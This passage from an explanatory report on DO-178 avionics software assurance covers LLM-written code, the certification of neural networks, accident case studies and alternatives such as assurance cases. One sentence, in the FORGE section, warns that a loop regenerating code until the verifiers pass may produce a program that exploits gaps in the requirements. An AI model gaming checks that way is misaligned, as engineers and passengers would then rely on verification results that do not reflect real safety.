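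Tan points out that repeatable output is not enough for validation, and that validation is not enough for qualification. The developer of a conventional generator can list every kind of block in a diagram and test the translation rule for each, but nobody can list every English sentence that might state a requirement. "Below 800 feet" and "under 800 feet" are different prompts, and a correct answer to one is only weak evidence that the answer to the other will be correct.

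If people verify all of the code a language model writes, it hardly matters whether the model would write the same code again. The company archives the source code and rebuilds the program from that, as it would if a human programmer had written the code and then left.

### Experiments on generated code

At Levels A to C, one objective of source code review is to check that the code conforms to a code standard. In *Comparative Analysis of the Code Generated by Popular Large Language Models (LLMs)*, Umer (2025) tested how well code from five free chatbots did this. He asked each chatbot for C++ code that calculates checksums and complies fully with MISRA C++, a set of rules for critical systems, and then ran a static analysis tool on the code.

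| Chatbot | Lines of code | Rule violations | Did it build? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 60 | 13 | No, two errors |
| ChatGPT | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The code with the fewest violations failed to build. The most common violation, 44 of the 155, was an automatic conversion between signed and unsigned numbers. Some were trivial. For example, 12 of ChatGPT's 18 came from a single line of example data. When Umer quoted one violated rule back to ChatGPT, it corrected the line. The study used one prompt and one answer per chatbot, and it tested GPT-4o and its contemporaries, which are now old. Its more durable lesson is that a static analyser finds such mistakes with little effort, whether a person or a model wrote the code.

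Checking how code behaves is harder than checking its style. Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a pipeline called FORGE in which a language model writes Java from a list of requirements. Other programs extract formal models from the Java and pass them to three verifiers. One checks individual functions, another checks how the whole state machine behaves over time, and the third proves properties such as freedom from deadlock. The pipeline turns each failure into a prompt for the language model to correct the code on its next attempt.

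The pipeline was tested on a small ground robot, the safety controller of an underwater vehicle and a robot that searches for gas leaks, which had 23, 51 and 81 requirements respectively and between about 220 and 618 lines of code. All 15 runs, five per system, produced code that passed every check, while none of 30 attempts to generate the code in one pass did. When the pipeline reported only compilation errors and withheld the verifiers' results, every run failed verification, so the success depended on those results and not just on the chance to try again.

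An applicant couldn't submit this to an authority as it stands. The proofs apply to the extracted models, so the programs that extract them automate part of the verification, and the applicant would have to qualify those programs or check their output. Wei and colleagues present it as an advantage that developers never need to read the formal models, but developers who did read them might notice a bad extraction. The applicant would still have to run tests on the target computer. The researchers also wrote the detailed requirements themselves, which they describe as a considerable effort. That effort matters a great deal, because a loop that runs until the verifiers pass can end with either a correct program or one that exploits a gap in the requirements.

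Wang, Farrell and colleagues (2025), in *Supporting Software Formal Verification with Large Language Models*, used a language model to help verify existing code, which had been generated from nine Lockheed Martin control designs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet turned each English requirement into a condition for a model checker called ESBMC to test. The combination reached 46.5% accuracy, about the same as NASA's established toolchain, with fewer false alarms. It also found violations the older tools had missed. Some generated conditions misrepresented the requirement, and the researchers concluded that people still need to monitor the process.

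A violation reported by such a check deserves more trust than a pass. When the checker reports a violation, it supplies the inputs, and an engineer can run the program with them to see whether the violation is real, as Wang and colleagues did. A pass gives the engineer nothing to run, and it can result from a badly translated requirement as well as from a satisfied one. Under the tool rules, a team can use the violations freely, but it needs a person to compare the generated condition with the requirement before it drops a test because of a pass.

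Tan's own trial divided the work in the same way for a wing spar. A model wrote the program that defines the spar's shape, and the program was used in the structural analysis only after it passed 23 automatic checks that Tan had set in advance. Conventional tools did the calculations. When there was too little evidence that the stress figures had converged, an engineer had to judge them, even though they looked favourable.

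### Why a trained network breaks the chain of evidence

Suppose the aircraft maker replaces the gear's lock sensors with cameras, and a trained network decides from each picture whether the leg is down and locked. The high-level requirement is still easy to write, but the low-level requirements are not, because no engineer can specify which patterns of pixels mean "locked" in enough detail for a programmer to code them. Training instead finds numbers that give the right answer on the pictures in the training set. A reviewer cannot trace any single number to a requirement or tell which numbers are extraneous.

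*CoDANN II*, an earlier study by EASA and the company Daedalean, described the link between requirements and implementation as "statistical rather than deterministic", a phrase quoted in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026). The 2026 paper also argues that traceability assumes the same input always gives the same output, and that a neural network violates this. That claim is too strong, because a network whose weights stay fixed after training can be perfectly repeatable. But it lacks an intermediate level of detail that a person can read and compare with the level above.

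The failure of structural coverage is harder to notice. The source code of a network is mostly a few loops that multiply and add, with perhaps one comparison per artificial neuron. Testing it with a handful of pictures would execute every statement and take every decision both ways, so coverage would be complete even if nobody had ever shown the network a leg covered in snow.

Testing the finished program against its high-level requirements still makes sense, but the results are weaker evidence when the program contains a learned component. An engineer who has tested the height comparison at 799, 800 and 801 feet, and can read the line of code, has good reason to expect the right answer at 5,000 feet. A learned component may give different results for two pictures that look identical to a person.

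### Evidence about data in place of evidence about design

EASA's approach to components that learn is "learning assurance". In an early paper quoted by Aviation Today (2021), the agency proposed to move the assurance effort to the data and the learning process. The applicant would show that the data are correct and representative, and then that what the network learned from samples also holds for data not used in training. *Ensuring the Trustworthy Development of AI Based Applications* (2025) describes learning assurance as EASA's equivalent of development assurance for conventional software.

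The closest equivalent to a coverage measure is coverage of the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network is supposed to work. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA wants evidence that this domain has no safety gaps, and suggests dividing it into small cells to check how much data each contains and how stable the network is there.

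The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of conditions. If the gear camera's domain has five conditions, such as speed, height, sun angle, rain and dirt on the lens, and the team divides each into ten bands, there are 10⁵ = 100,000 cells. With ten conditions there are ten billion. The cells also cover only the conditions that somebody listed. If snow is not on the list, every cell can be full while the data include no snow-covered leg. This measure cannot reveal such an omission, whereas structural coverage of ordinary code can expose a requirement that nobody thought of.

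### Copying a frozen network exactly

The older kind of evidence does work for one part of the job, which is turning a trained network into a version for the aircraft. EASA's guidance and the industry's draft standard, ED-324, both describe a W-shaped process, which is two V-shaped ones in a row. In the first, a team designs, trains and verifies the network on ordinary computers. In the second, engineers build the aircraft version and show that it reproduces the trained network. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025), a study by Airbus Helicopters and the French research agency ONERA, describes what the second step involves.

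A document connects the two halves by defining every operation in the frozen network and the order in which data flow between them. It serves roughly as the low-level requirements. Engineers can implement it under DO-178, and reviews, trace links, tests, coverage and object-code checks keep their usual meaning, because a person can read a requirement such as "multiply these two tables of numbers" and compare it with the code.

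The copy is seldom identical by default. Computers round their results, so adding three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and a processor that multiplies and adds in one step rounds once where another rounds twice. Valot and colleagues therefore set a budget for the difference. Let E be the trained network's largest error on the test data, D the largest difference between the trained network and the copy on the same data, and R the largest error that the requirement allows. The copy's error can be at most E + D, so it is enough to show that

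D ≤ R − E.

Suppose the gear camera's network estimates the angle of the leg, the requirement allows an error of 5 degrees, and the trained network is never off by more than 3.8 degrees on the test pictures. The copy may then differ from the trained network by up to 1.2 degrees on any of those pictures. If the trained network's error reached 5 degrees, the copy would have to match it exactly, which would mean specifying the number format, the order of every operation and the hardware unit that performs it.

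Valot and colleagues showed on several industrial networks that the copies could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers or on an embedded computer. This preserves whatever confidence came from the first half of the process but adds none, because a network that mistakes a half-extended landing gear leg for a locked one will make the same mistake in flight.

### Checking every answer against a table

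Some neural networks are trained to reproduce answers that have already been calculated. ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems, chooses its advice to pilots from large tables calculated in advance. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of these tables takes up more than 2 gigabytes even after engineers shrank it by a factor of about 180, while a current flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. A small neural network can replace the table, but it gets some entries wrong, and wrong advice could turn an aircraft towards the one it should avoid.

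Engineers can deal with this by adding a "safety net". They run the network on every entry in the table and store the ones it gets wrong in a second, much smaller table. In flight, the system looks in the small table first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there. Christensen and colleagues, at the German Aerospace Center, tried many network designs on two simplified open-source versions of the system. The best networks reproduced at least 97% of the entries. Together, the network and the small table reproduced every entry correctly, and were almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice.

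The method recovers most of the evidence lost by using a trained network, because the table is a complete low-level requirement and the team has tested all of it. But the guarantee covers only the points in the table, and real encounters fall between them. Other researchers had earlier proved agreement over whole regions, though only with both aircraft at fixed speeds. The full systems have tables up to 10,000 times larger than these simplified ones. The method also doesn't work for the gear camera, since nobody has a table that lists the right answer for every possible picture.

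### Monitors around the network

If nobody can verify a component well enough, designers can compensate with a strongly assured guard or a different backup. Tan credits this idea to Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who suggested it in 2025. The spoiler program and its monitor follow the same principle.

This works when checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Choosing the best way to avoid another aircraft is difficult, but a short conventional program can calculate whether a proposed turn would bring the two closer together. But the only reliable way to check the gear camera's report that the leg is locked is to detect the lock by other means, such as the sensor the camera was meant to replace. A monitor can at least reject pictures that are too dark or unlike anything in the training data, but the aircraft loses the camera's function each time.

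For small networks, proof can reduce reliance on monitors. Christensen and colleagues describe a tool called Reluplex that proved ten safety properties of early collision avoidance networks, but its running time grows exponentially with network size.

### What the authorities have proposed

EASA has gone furthest in public. It published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, partly in response to the EU AI Act. They set general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and cover systems that assist people or work with them. Comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet published its replies, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal will apply the standards to particular areas of aviation. EASA's terms of reference allow it to amend its certification specifications and the related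 means of compliance, so the European documents that refer to DO-178C could also change.

The agency's concept paper, which applicants can read as a preview of later rules, is further ahead. In June 2026, EASA (2026) published a draft third issue of the paper that adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which a human may be remote or absent. The agency accepted comments until 12 August.

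The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety assurance in 2024. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before approval from those that keep learning in service, and favours starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap is a plan, so applicants cannot use it to show compliance as AC 20-115D allows them to do with DO-178C.

The document closest to a counterpart of DO-178C for trained networks is ED-324, which SAE International and EUROCAE are writing together and SAE publishes as ARP6983. According to slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), the first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled examples and don't change in service, and only at Level C and below. It excludes human factors and information security. The comment period opened on 1 August 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025), when publication was planned for the end of that year. The target then moved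 to December 2026, and in October Tan still described the standard as a draft. EUROCAE also plans a supporting document and a study of reinforcement learning, both for June 2027.

Some applications at lower assurance levels may not need to wait. Christensen and colleagues cite work showing that conventional development assurance can accommodate certain learned components up to Level C, including one that recognises runway signs. The first issue of ED-324 does not cover the gear camera, which is at Level A.

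## Whether the evidence shows that software is safe

None of the 22 kinds of life cycle data in DO-178C explains why software that satisfies the objectives should be safe. RTCA's stated aim was to help companies build software that does its job and is safe enough to satisfy the airworthiness rules. An applicant's records show that it met the objectives, but readers have to work out for themselves why that makes the software safe. In September 2012, the FAA and NASA agreed to have that reasoning written down. *Explicate ’78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018) presents the result, a reconstruction of the argument that DO-178C implies but does not state.

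### The argument behind the objectives

Michael Holloway and Patrick Graydon, both of NASA, wrote the argument as an assurance case, in which every conclusion comes with its evidence and a warrant, the reason the evidence is enough. For the gear warning, the conclusion might be that the test switch works at any height, and the evidence might be the result of TC-9. The warrant would have to be a reason why one test at 2,000 feet is enough for every height above 800.

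The researchers who wrote out the argument implicit in DO-178C started with Level D and worked up to Level A. They used the document's wording wherever they could, added as few reasons of their own as possible, and did not judge the argument until they had finished it. The FAA's former chief scientist for software reviewed the drafts, and nobody at two public presentations expressed strong doubts that the argument matched the document.

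At Level D, the conclusion that the software is acceptably safe depends on the claims that the high-level requirements properly refine the system requirements given to the software, so that HLR-7 agrees with SYS-4, and that the executable object code satisfies the high-level requirements. Together, these claims show that the software is correct. To get from "correct" to "safe", Holloway and Graydon had to assume that a separate safety process has made sure the system requirements are valid.

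A second argument gives reasons for confidence in the first. Most of the objectives about processes belong there, and so does much else:

| Software level | Added to the argument that the software is correct | Added to the argument for confidence |
|---|---|---|
| D | High-level requirements agree with system requirements, and object code agrees with high-level requirements | Planning, configuration management, quality assurance, certification liaison, and tests that cover the high-level requirements |
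| C | High-level requirements are verifiable and follow the company's standard, and algorithms are accurate | Low-level requirements, architecture, source code and statement coverage |
| B | Six objectives on verifiability and on compatibility with the target computer | Decision coverage, and independence for many more checks |
| A | Nothing | MC/DC, checks on untraceable object code, and still more independence |

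An applicant at Level A makes the same claims about its software as an applicant at Level B but gives more evidence for them.

Holloway and Graydon found that, at most steps, neither DO-178C nor its supporting volume, DO-248C, explains why a set of objectives is sufficient, so the warrant is only an assertion that it is. Statement coverage and independence are among the few exceptions. One objective is that the high-level requirements are accurate, but DO-178C does not define an accurate requirement. It also lists qualities that all life cycle data should have, such as being complete and unambiguous, but no objective requires anyone to show that the data have them.

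The pair also made six observations about whether the argument is adequate. The first two were that it relies heavily on the separate safety process and on the system requirements. They could judge adequacy only qualitatively, because any number for how well a given objective works would have been a guess.

The argument establishes safety only if several conditions outside the applicant's records hold. The system requirements must be correct, and working through the objectives must reveal any code that departs from them. Conditions in flight must be those the developers expected. The additional objectives at higher levels must provide the extra confidence those levels need. Accidents and incidents give some evidence on each condition, though in several of the cases below the software predates DO-178B or the edition of DO-178 applied to it is not on record.

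### Correct software with the wrong requirement

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) seemed too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On both flights that sensor gave a false high reading, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

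In its final report on the Lion Air crash, published in October 2019, Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee concluded that Boeing had judged the reliance on one sensor to be acceptable and that the design met all the certification requirements. Boeing's judgement depended on assumptions about how pilots would respond to a malfunction. Those assumptions followed industry guidelines but were wrong. The committee did not trace the crash to code that failed to meet its requirements.

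Investigators did find display software on the Boeing 737 MAX that failed to meet its requirements. Every aircraft should have alerted its crew when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only on those with an optional angle-of-attack indicator. Boeing discovered this in 2017, after deliveries had begun, and left the correction for a later update. A test written from the requirement and run without the optional indicator would have caught the error, which is the kind that DO-178B's objectives are meant to prevent.

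The more serious mistake was in the hazard classification. Boeing's assessors had rated unintended MCAS operation as major within the normal range of flight. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that the simulator sessions behind this rating had not simulated a failed sensor, which sets off several other warnings at the same time. During the programme, Boeing also increased the movement MCAS could command at low speed from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unintended activation in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic.

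Delegation made it harder for the FAA to notice problems with MCAS. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's proposals independently. The panel also heard of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted on the FAA's behalf.

A higher software level would probably not have prevented the 737 MAX crashes by itself. Independent reviewers, MC/DC and object code checks would have confirmed that the program acted on one sensor, as its requirement specified. A catastrophic rating would have helped because the rules for large aeroplanes do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophic condition. Boeing would have had to use the second sensor, as it did in the corrected version.

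A similar mistake preceded Boeing's. In September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed on a wet runway at Warsaw in a tailwind, touched down on one wheel first, and ran off the end, killing two people. To keep the ground spoilers from rising in flight, its software raised them only when both main wheels carried enough weight or turned fast enough. The wheels did neither for about nine seconds. The software met its requirement, but nobody had considered such a landing when writing that requirement.

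Both editions of DO-178 leave such decisions to the system engineers, as its defenders can fairly point out. But the system and software processes meet at the system requirements and the derived requirements, and an authority learns almost nothing from even a complete set of software records about whether the safety assessors were right.

### Faults that got past the objectives

Some software faults have also survived the checks on code. On 1 August 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when its nose rose without command. It climbed to about 41,000 feet while its speed fell from 270 to 158 knots, and the stall warning came on. The crew regained control and returned to Perth.

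The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to the unit that measures the aircraft's motion. One of the unit's accelerometers had failed in 2001, and the unit had stopped using it. When another accelerometer failed during the flight, a software error let the unit use the first one again and send its false readings to the autopilot and the primary flight computers. The ATSB explained that testers had checked the software against the initial design requirements, which did not include this combination of failures, so nobody had tested for it. The FAA ordered airlines to install an older version of the software.

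Whether to call this a coding fault or a missing requirement is partly subjective. Any engineer would have agreed that the unit should ignore a sensor it had identified as broken. But testers and reviewers work from the written requirements, which did not cover a sequence of two failures four years apart.

In 2015, the FAA issued a directive on the units that control the Boeing 787's generators. Boeing had found in laboratory tests that a counter in the units' software overflowed after 248 days of continuous power, which would make each unit shut down its generator. A signed 32-bit counter that goes up every hundredth of a second overflows after about that long (2³¹ ÷ 100 ÷ 86,400 ≈ 248.6 days). All four main units ran the same software, so if they had been switched on at the same time, they would shut down their generators together, and the FAA warned that the crew could then lose control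 of the aircraft.

Boeing developed the 787 while DO-178B was the current edition. DO-178B's guidance on robustness testing suggests test cases for arithmetic overflow in time-related functions, which covers the 787's counter fault. Complete structural coverage would not have revealed the fault, because the line that adds one to the counter runs correctly 2³¹ − 1 times before the counter overflows. In this case the recorded evidence was weaker than the objectives made it look, but the fault came to light before it harmed anyone.

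On 7 October 2008, Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330 flying from Singapore to Perth, pitched down twice without command, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three air data units had begun to send spikes, or brief false values, for the angle of attack. The flight control computers handled a single spike by holding the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If another spike was present just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers accepted it as real and put the nose down to prevent a stall, although the aircraft was not stalling.

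*Single Event Upset*, an article from the Belgian space-weather centre SIDC, quotes the ATSB's conclusion that a "design limitation" in the computers' software had combined with the failure of the air data unit. The programmers had implemented the algorithm they were given, so a reviewer comparing the code with the low-level requirements would have found no discrepancy. To find the flaw, a reviewer comparing the low-level requirements with the high-level ones would have had to imagine two spikes with a particular gap between them.

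The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, which gives a rate of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is within the 10⁻⁷ that authorities tolerate for a hazardous condition, but about 36 times the limit for a catastrophic one. A rate estimated from one event is very uncertain.

Both the 777 and the A330 programmes began before RTCA published DO-178B, so they are only indirect evidence about it. In both upsets, the software handled each fault separately, but nobody had considered a particular order or timing of faults. Tests written from requirements are good at finding code that contradicts a requirement, but much worse at finding situations the requirements do not mention.

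### When the computer itself changes a value

Every test in a DO-178 project depends on the computer storing numbers reliably, but at cruising altitude a high-energy particle sometimes strikes a chip and changes a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Engineers call this a single event upset.

Suppose the gear warning stores its threshold of 800 feet in ordinary memory. In binary, 800 is 1100100000. If a particle flips the first digit, the number becomes 288. An aircraft at 600 feet with its gear up then gets no warning, because 600 is not less than 288. The threshold stays wrong until the program next reloads it. The requirements, code, tests, coverage and object code are all unaffected.

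Airbus suspects that such an upset led to its largest recall. According to the NTSB's preliminary findings, reprinted in Adam Report's *Airbus A320-232, N605JB, incident occurred on October 30, 2025* (2026), a JetBlue A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet in smooth air when it pitched down and lost about 100 feet. Four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, says the event lasted four to five seconds and probably happened as control passed from one elevator and aileron computer (ELAC) to another.

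On 28 November 2025, Airbus told airlines it had found that the ELAC B model of this computer was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. In the message, quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, Airbus warned that the worst case was an elevator movement that could overstress the aircraft. The authorities ordered airlines to fix the affected aircraft before their next flight.

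The fix was to return to the previous version, L103+, by loading it or swapping the computer. AeroMorning's *Why Has the ELAC L104 Alert Turned into a Global Recall?* reports that about 6,000 aircraft worldwide, more than half of the active fleet, needed the fix, and that neither ELAC B with earlier software nor the newer ELAC E had the problem. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the American share at about 550 of 2,007 aircraft, with three hours' work on each.

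Airbus considered the same hardware safe with older software, so the software version mattered. It is less certain that a particle started the upset. According to SIDC, Airbus tried many scenarios on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all of them except an upset caused by radiation. The strength of that conclusion depends on how complete the list of scenarios was. SIDC notes that no burst of solar protons was in progress on 30 October, and considers a cosmic ray from outside the solar system the more likely trigger.

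More than seven months after the recall, EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) still described a malfunction of the computer as only a "possible contributing factor". The NTSB used similar words about the software's design while its investigation was still open.

The L104 update was itself meant to improve safety. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among improvements to flight envelope protection, the functions that stop pilots from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Airbus' *Further preventing loss of control in flight* (2025) explains that the company wanted its older models to come as close as possible to the A350 in preventing loss of control. Airbus credits these protections with cutting such accidents by 90% compared with the previous generation of aircraft. Removing L104 therefore eliminated a rare hazard but temporarily gave up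 some of that protection.

Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, explains how a change in software can expose a weakness in hardware. Airliners rely mainly on redundancy for protection. If three channels do the same calculation and vote on the result, the other two outvote a channel with a flipped bit. Software can add to this protection, and EASA required it to when Daniels worked on the A380's landing gear system. The team's software kept three copies of all critical data, one of them with every bit reversed, and restored any copy that disagreed with the other two. Under this scheme, the gear warning would have two copies reading 800 and one reading 288, and would go on using 800.

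He suggests that L104 added a function that the other channels did not cross-check, and that its software lacked this kind of protection. He calls this a guess because Airbus has published nothing more.

Neither edition's table of objectives has a row for upsets. DO-248C contains a discussion paper with a long list of protections, and EASA published guidance on radiation effects in 2018, but a software team has to verify such protections only if someone has written a requirement for them. Responsibility can also be divided. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that it met Airbus's specifications and that software outside Thales's responsibility supported the function in question, according to *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025).

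Upsets are probably common. SIDC quotes researchers as saying that memory on aircraft could suffer around 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm in November 2025. If each of 6,000 aircraft had one megabyte of exposed memory, an invented but modest figure, that would be about 360 errors an hour across the fleet. One error in the wrong place is enough to cause harm. Nearly all of them cause none, which is good evidence that system designers protect their aircraft well, but that evidence doesn't come from the software objectives.

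### Whether more objectives bring more confidence

A software level is useful only if meeting more objectives makes dangerous faults rarer. Nobody has published the data to test whether it does, and the one comparison of code from Levels A and B found no significant difference in faults.

Defenders of the standard, including Daniels, point to the accident record. Over 22,000 jets were in service by 2014, and investigators had not blamed a software failure for the loss of any of them in passenger service, a record few other industries can match. At 3,000 hours a year each, such a fleet flies 660 million hours in ten years. With no crashes due to software failure in that time, an observer could be 95% confident that the rate of such crashes was below 3 ÷ 660 million, or about 4.5 per billion hours, for all the software on an aircraft together.

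The record has limits, though, as evidence for the objectives:

- It depends on what counts as a software failure. If the term covers only code that departs from its requirements, the 737 MAX crashes do not count. If it covers software that did something dangerous, they do.
- It measures whole aircraft. Pilots recovered the Malaysia Airlines 777, and monitors, backups and flight tests catch faults too, without any credit under DO-178.
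- There is no comparison group. Nobody flies a similar fleet with software from a lighter process, so the record can't show which objectives helped, or whether any did.
- It cannot separate Level A from Level B. A clean record at both levels is equally consistent with the extra objectives working perfectly and with their doing nothing.

A committee of the US National Research Council, chaired by Daniel Jackson of MIT, argued against this kind of assurance in general in *Software for Dependable Systems: Sufficient Evidence?* (2007). The committee argued that a developer should state explicitly what its system will do and under what conditions, and give direct evidence for that claim. Following a prescribed process is at best indirect evidence, since it shows how people worked. The committee accepted that aviation had a good record but thought that strict certification might have helped mainly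 by encouraging a culture in which engineers pay close attention to safety.

John McDermid of the University of York had made a similar complaint in *Software Safety: Where's the Evidence?* (2001), arguing that standards assign techniques to integrity levels without data showing that the techniques deliver that integrity. He wanted developers to identify the specific ways software could contribute to a hazard and collect evidence about each of them in the finished product. For the gear warning, this would mean identifying what could keep it silent on approach and showing that none of those things can happen, which 100% MC/DC does not show.

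Rushby's argument is the most troubling for a regulator. He accepts that the aviation method has worked, but argues that nobody knows why. Its success may depend on factors the standard does not mention, such as experienced engineers, cautious companies and designs that change slowly. If so, a new company could satisfy every objective without them, or a new technique could remove whatever made the old evidence reliable, and authorities would have no warning until aircraft started to fail.

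One reply is that the critics exaggerate how much of DO-178 is about process. Tests on the object code, coverage measurements and comparisons of code with requirements are all direct evidence about the product. The NASA reconstruction supports this, because its main argument at every level concerns the software itself, and the objectives about processes fall almost entirely into the argument for confidence. A stronger criticism is that DO-178 does not link these results to particular hazards. If a requirement to flash a maintenance light and a requirement to keep the wings level are in the same component, the same objectives apply to both.

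Another reply is that fixed objectives are useful in practice. An applicant knows in advance what it must produce, two reviewers will usually agree on whether it exists, and a manager with a deadline cannot argue that 92% MC/DC coverage is 100%. With an open-ended safety argument, all of this depends on the skill and independence of the reviewers.

Both replies are good reasons to keep the objectives, but neither answers Rushby, because what the objectives contribute is still unknown. Holloway and Graydon identify the same gap in the document itself when they point out its missing warrants.

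### Writing the argument down

The National Research Council and McDermid favoured having each applicant write its own assurance case instead. Britain's Ministry of Defence and several other industries already require a version called a safety case. Holloway and Graydon define a safety case as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. They dropped the usual requirement that the argument be "compelling, comprehensible and valid", because a safety case can lack those qualities.

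For the gear warning, the top claim might be that the crew always hear the warning in time to act if the gear is not locked on approach. The applicant would have to argue that 800 feet gives them enough time, that they will know the warning is unavailable if the height signal is lost, that a flipped bit cannot silence the warning, and that the code meets HLR-7. DO-178 data would support the last of these claims very well. The first three need evidence from a simulator, the system design and the hardware analysis, and a reviewer could see at once if any of it was missing.

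An explicit argument might well have helped with MCAS, because someone would have had to state, with evidence, that pilots would respond in time to repeated nose-down commands while other warnings sounded. But Boeing did record its assumptions about pilots in its safety analysis, and reviewers accepted them. An assurance case makes a weak assumption easier to find, but reviewers still have to look for it.

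Experience in Britain gives reason for caution. In September 2006, an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors and officials had finished a safety case for the aircraft the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the danger that destroyed the aircraft. The people preparing it had assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the work as paperwork to confirm this.

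Nancy Leveson, whose satellite study measured what MC/DC adds to testing, has argued that bias is built into safety cases, because someone who sets out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and tend to overlook evidence that it isn't. She also pointed out that nobody had shown by experiment that safety cases make systems safer, the same objection McDermid made to process standards.

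Attempts to calculate how much confidence an assurance argument deserves haven't worked so far. In 2017, Graydon and Holloway examined a dozen published techniques and found examples in which each gave an implausible result. An authority that replaced DO-178C with assurance cases would have to judge each case by reading it carefully, and would need many more people who can do that.

### Three properties in place of 71 objectives

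The Overarching Properties are a compromise between a long list of objectives and a free-form argument. They came from a group of regulators, companies and researchers that the FAA began to assemble around 2015 to look for simpler ways of approving aircraft systems. An applicant would show that its product has three properties, and could choose which evidence to use. Holloway published an explanation of the properties for NASA in 2019.

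| Property | What the applicant shows | What would violate it in the gear warning |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The defined intended behaviour is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour | 800 feet is too low, or nothing covers a missing height |
| Correctness | The implementation is correct with respect to its defined intended behaviour, under foreseeable operating conditions | Misplaced brackets, or a flipped bit in the threshold |
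| Innocuity | Any part of the implementation that the defined intended behaviour does not require has no unacceptable impact | A leftover line silences the warning above a certain speed |

The properties apply to a whole system, a computer or a program, so an applicant cannot leave it to another document to show that the requirements are right. MCAS would have failed on intent, since pilots did not want a function that overruled them because of one bad sensor. If Airbus is right about the cause of the malfunction, the A320's computer failed on correctness, since radiation at cruising altitude is a foreseeable condition. The definition of correctness under DO-178 does not mention operating conditions, so engineers have to include them in the requirements.

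DO-178C requires a team to remove extraneous code. Innocuity would replace that rule with a looser one, letting the code stay if the applicant could show that it does no harm. This would suit off-the-shelf software, which usually comes with many functions that the aircraft will never use. But showing that unneeded code is harmless may take more work than removing it.

A reviewer cannot work out from three sentences how much evidence is enough. An applicant would still have to argue that its product has each property, so approval would still depend on an assurance case and the reviewer's judgement, though the case would have three fixed top-level claims. The software levels would also need a replacement. Otherwise, the amount of evidence for Level A and Level D functions would be open to negotiation on every project.

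Trials have been small. Engineers in RESSAC, a French research project, worked with the properties and published their experience in 2018, and Zamira Daw, Scott Beecher and colleagues, including Holloway and Graydon, described an industrial case study in 2021. This work suggests that engineers who know the properties well can organise evidence around them, much of which they would have collected under DO-178C anyway. It does not show whether a company new to aviation could do so, whether two authorities would reach the same verdict on the same argument, or whether the resulting software would have fewer dangerous faults.

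The FAA does not offer the properties as a means of compliance in AC 20-115D, so an applicant who wanted to use them would have to propose them as an alternative method and persuade the agency on each project. An experiment could settle the matter by having several teams build the same function under DO-178C and under the properties, with faults planted in both the requirements and the code. It would be expensive, and neither regulators nor manufacturers have offered to pay for it.

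## What other software regulation takes from this model

Engineers who write software for trains, cars, factories and medical devices also grade, plan and record their work, much as avionics engineers do. Six elements found in both editions of DO-178 make sense on their own: rigour that depends on the possible harm, a plan agreed before the work starts, evidence about the exact program released, explicit rules on trusting tools, independent checks, and re-examination after a change. Nobody knows which objectives keep aircraft safe, so a regulator who borrows one element can't assume it will produce a safety record like aviation's.

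### Grading by the possible harm

| Standard or law | Field | Grades, from lowest to highest | What determines the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| DO-178B and DO-178C | Aircraft | E to A | The worst failure condition the software could contribute to |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial safety systems | SIL 1 to 4 | How far the safety function has to reduce a risk |
| ISO 26262 | Road vehicles | QM, then ASIL A to D | Severity, how often the situation arises, and whether the driver can control it |
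| EN 50128, replaced by EN 50716 in 2023 | Railways | Basic integrity, then SIL 1 to 4 | The rate of dangerous failures the railway can tolerate |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | A to C | The injury still possible after protections outside the software |
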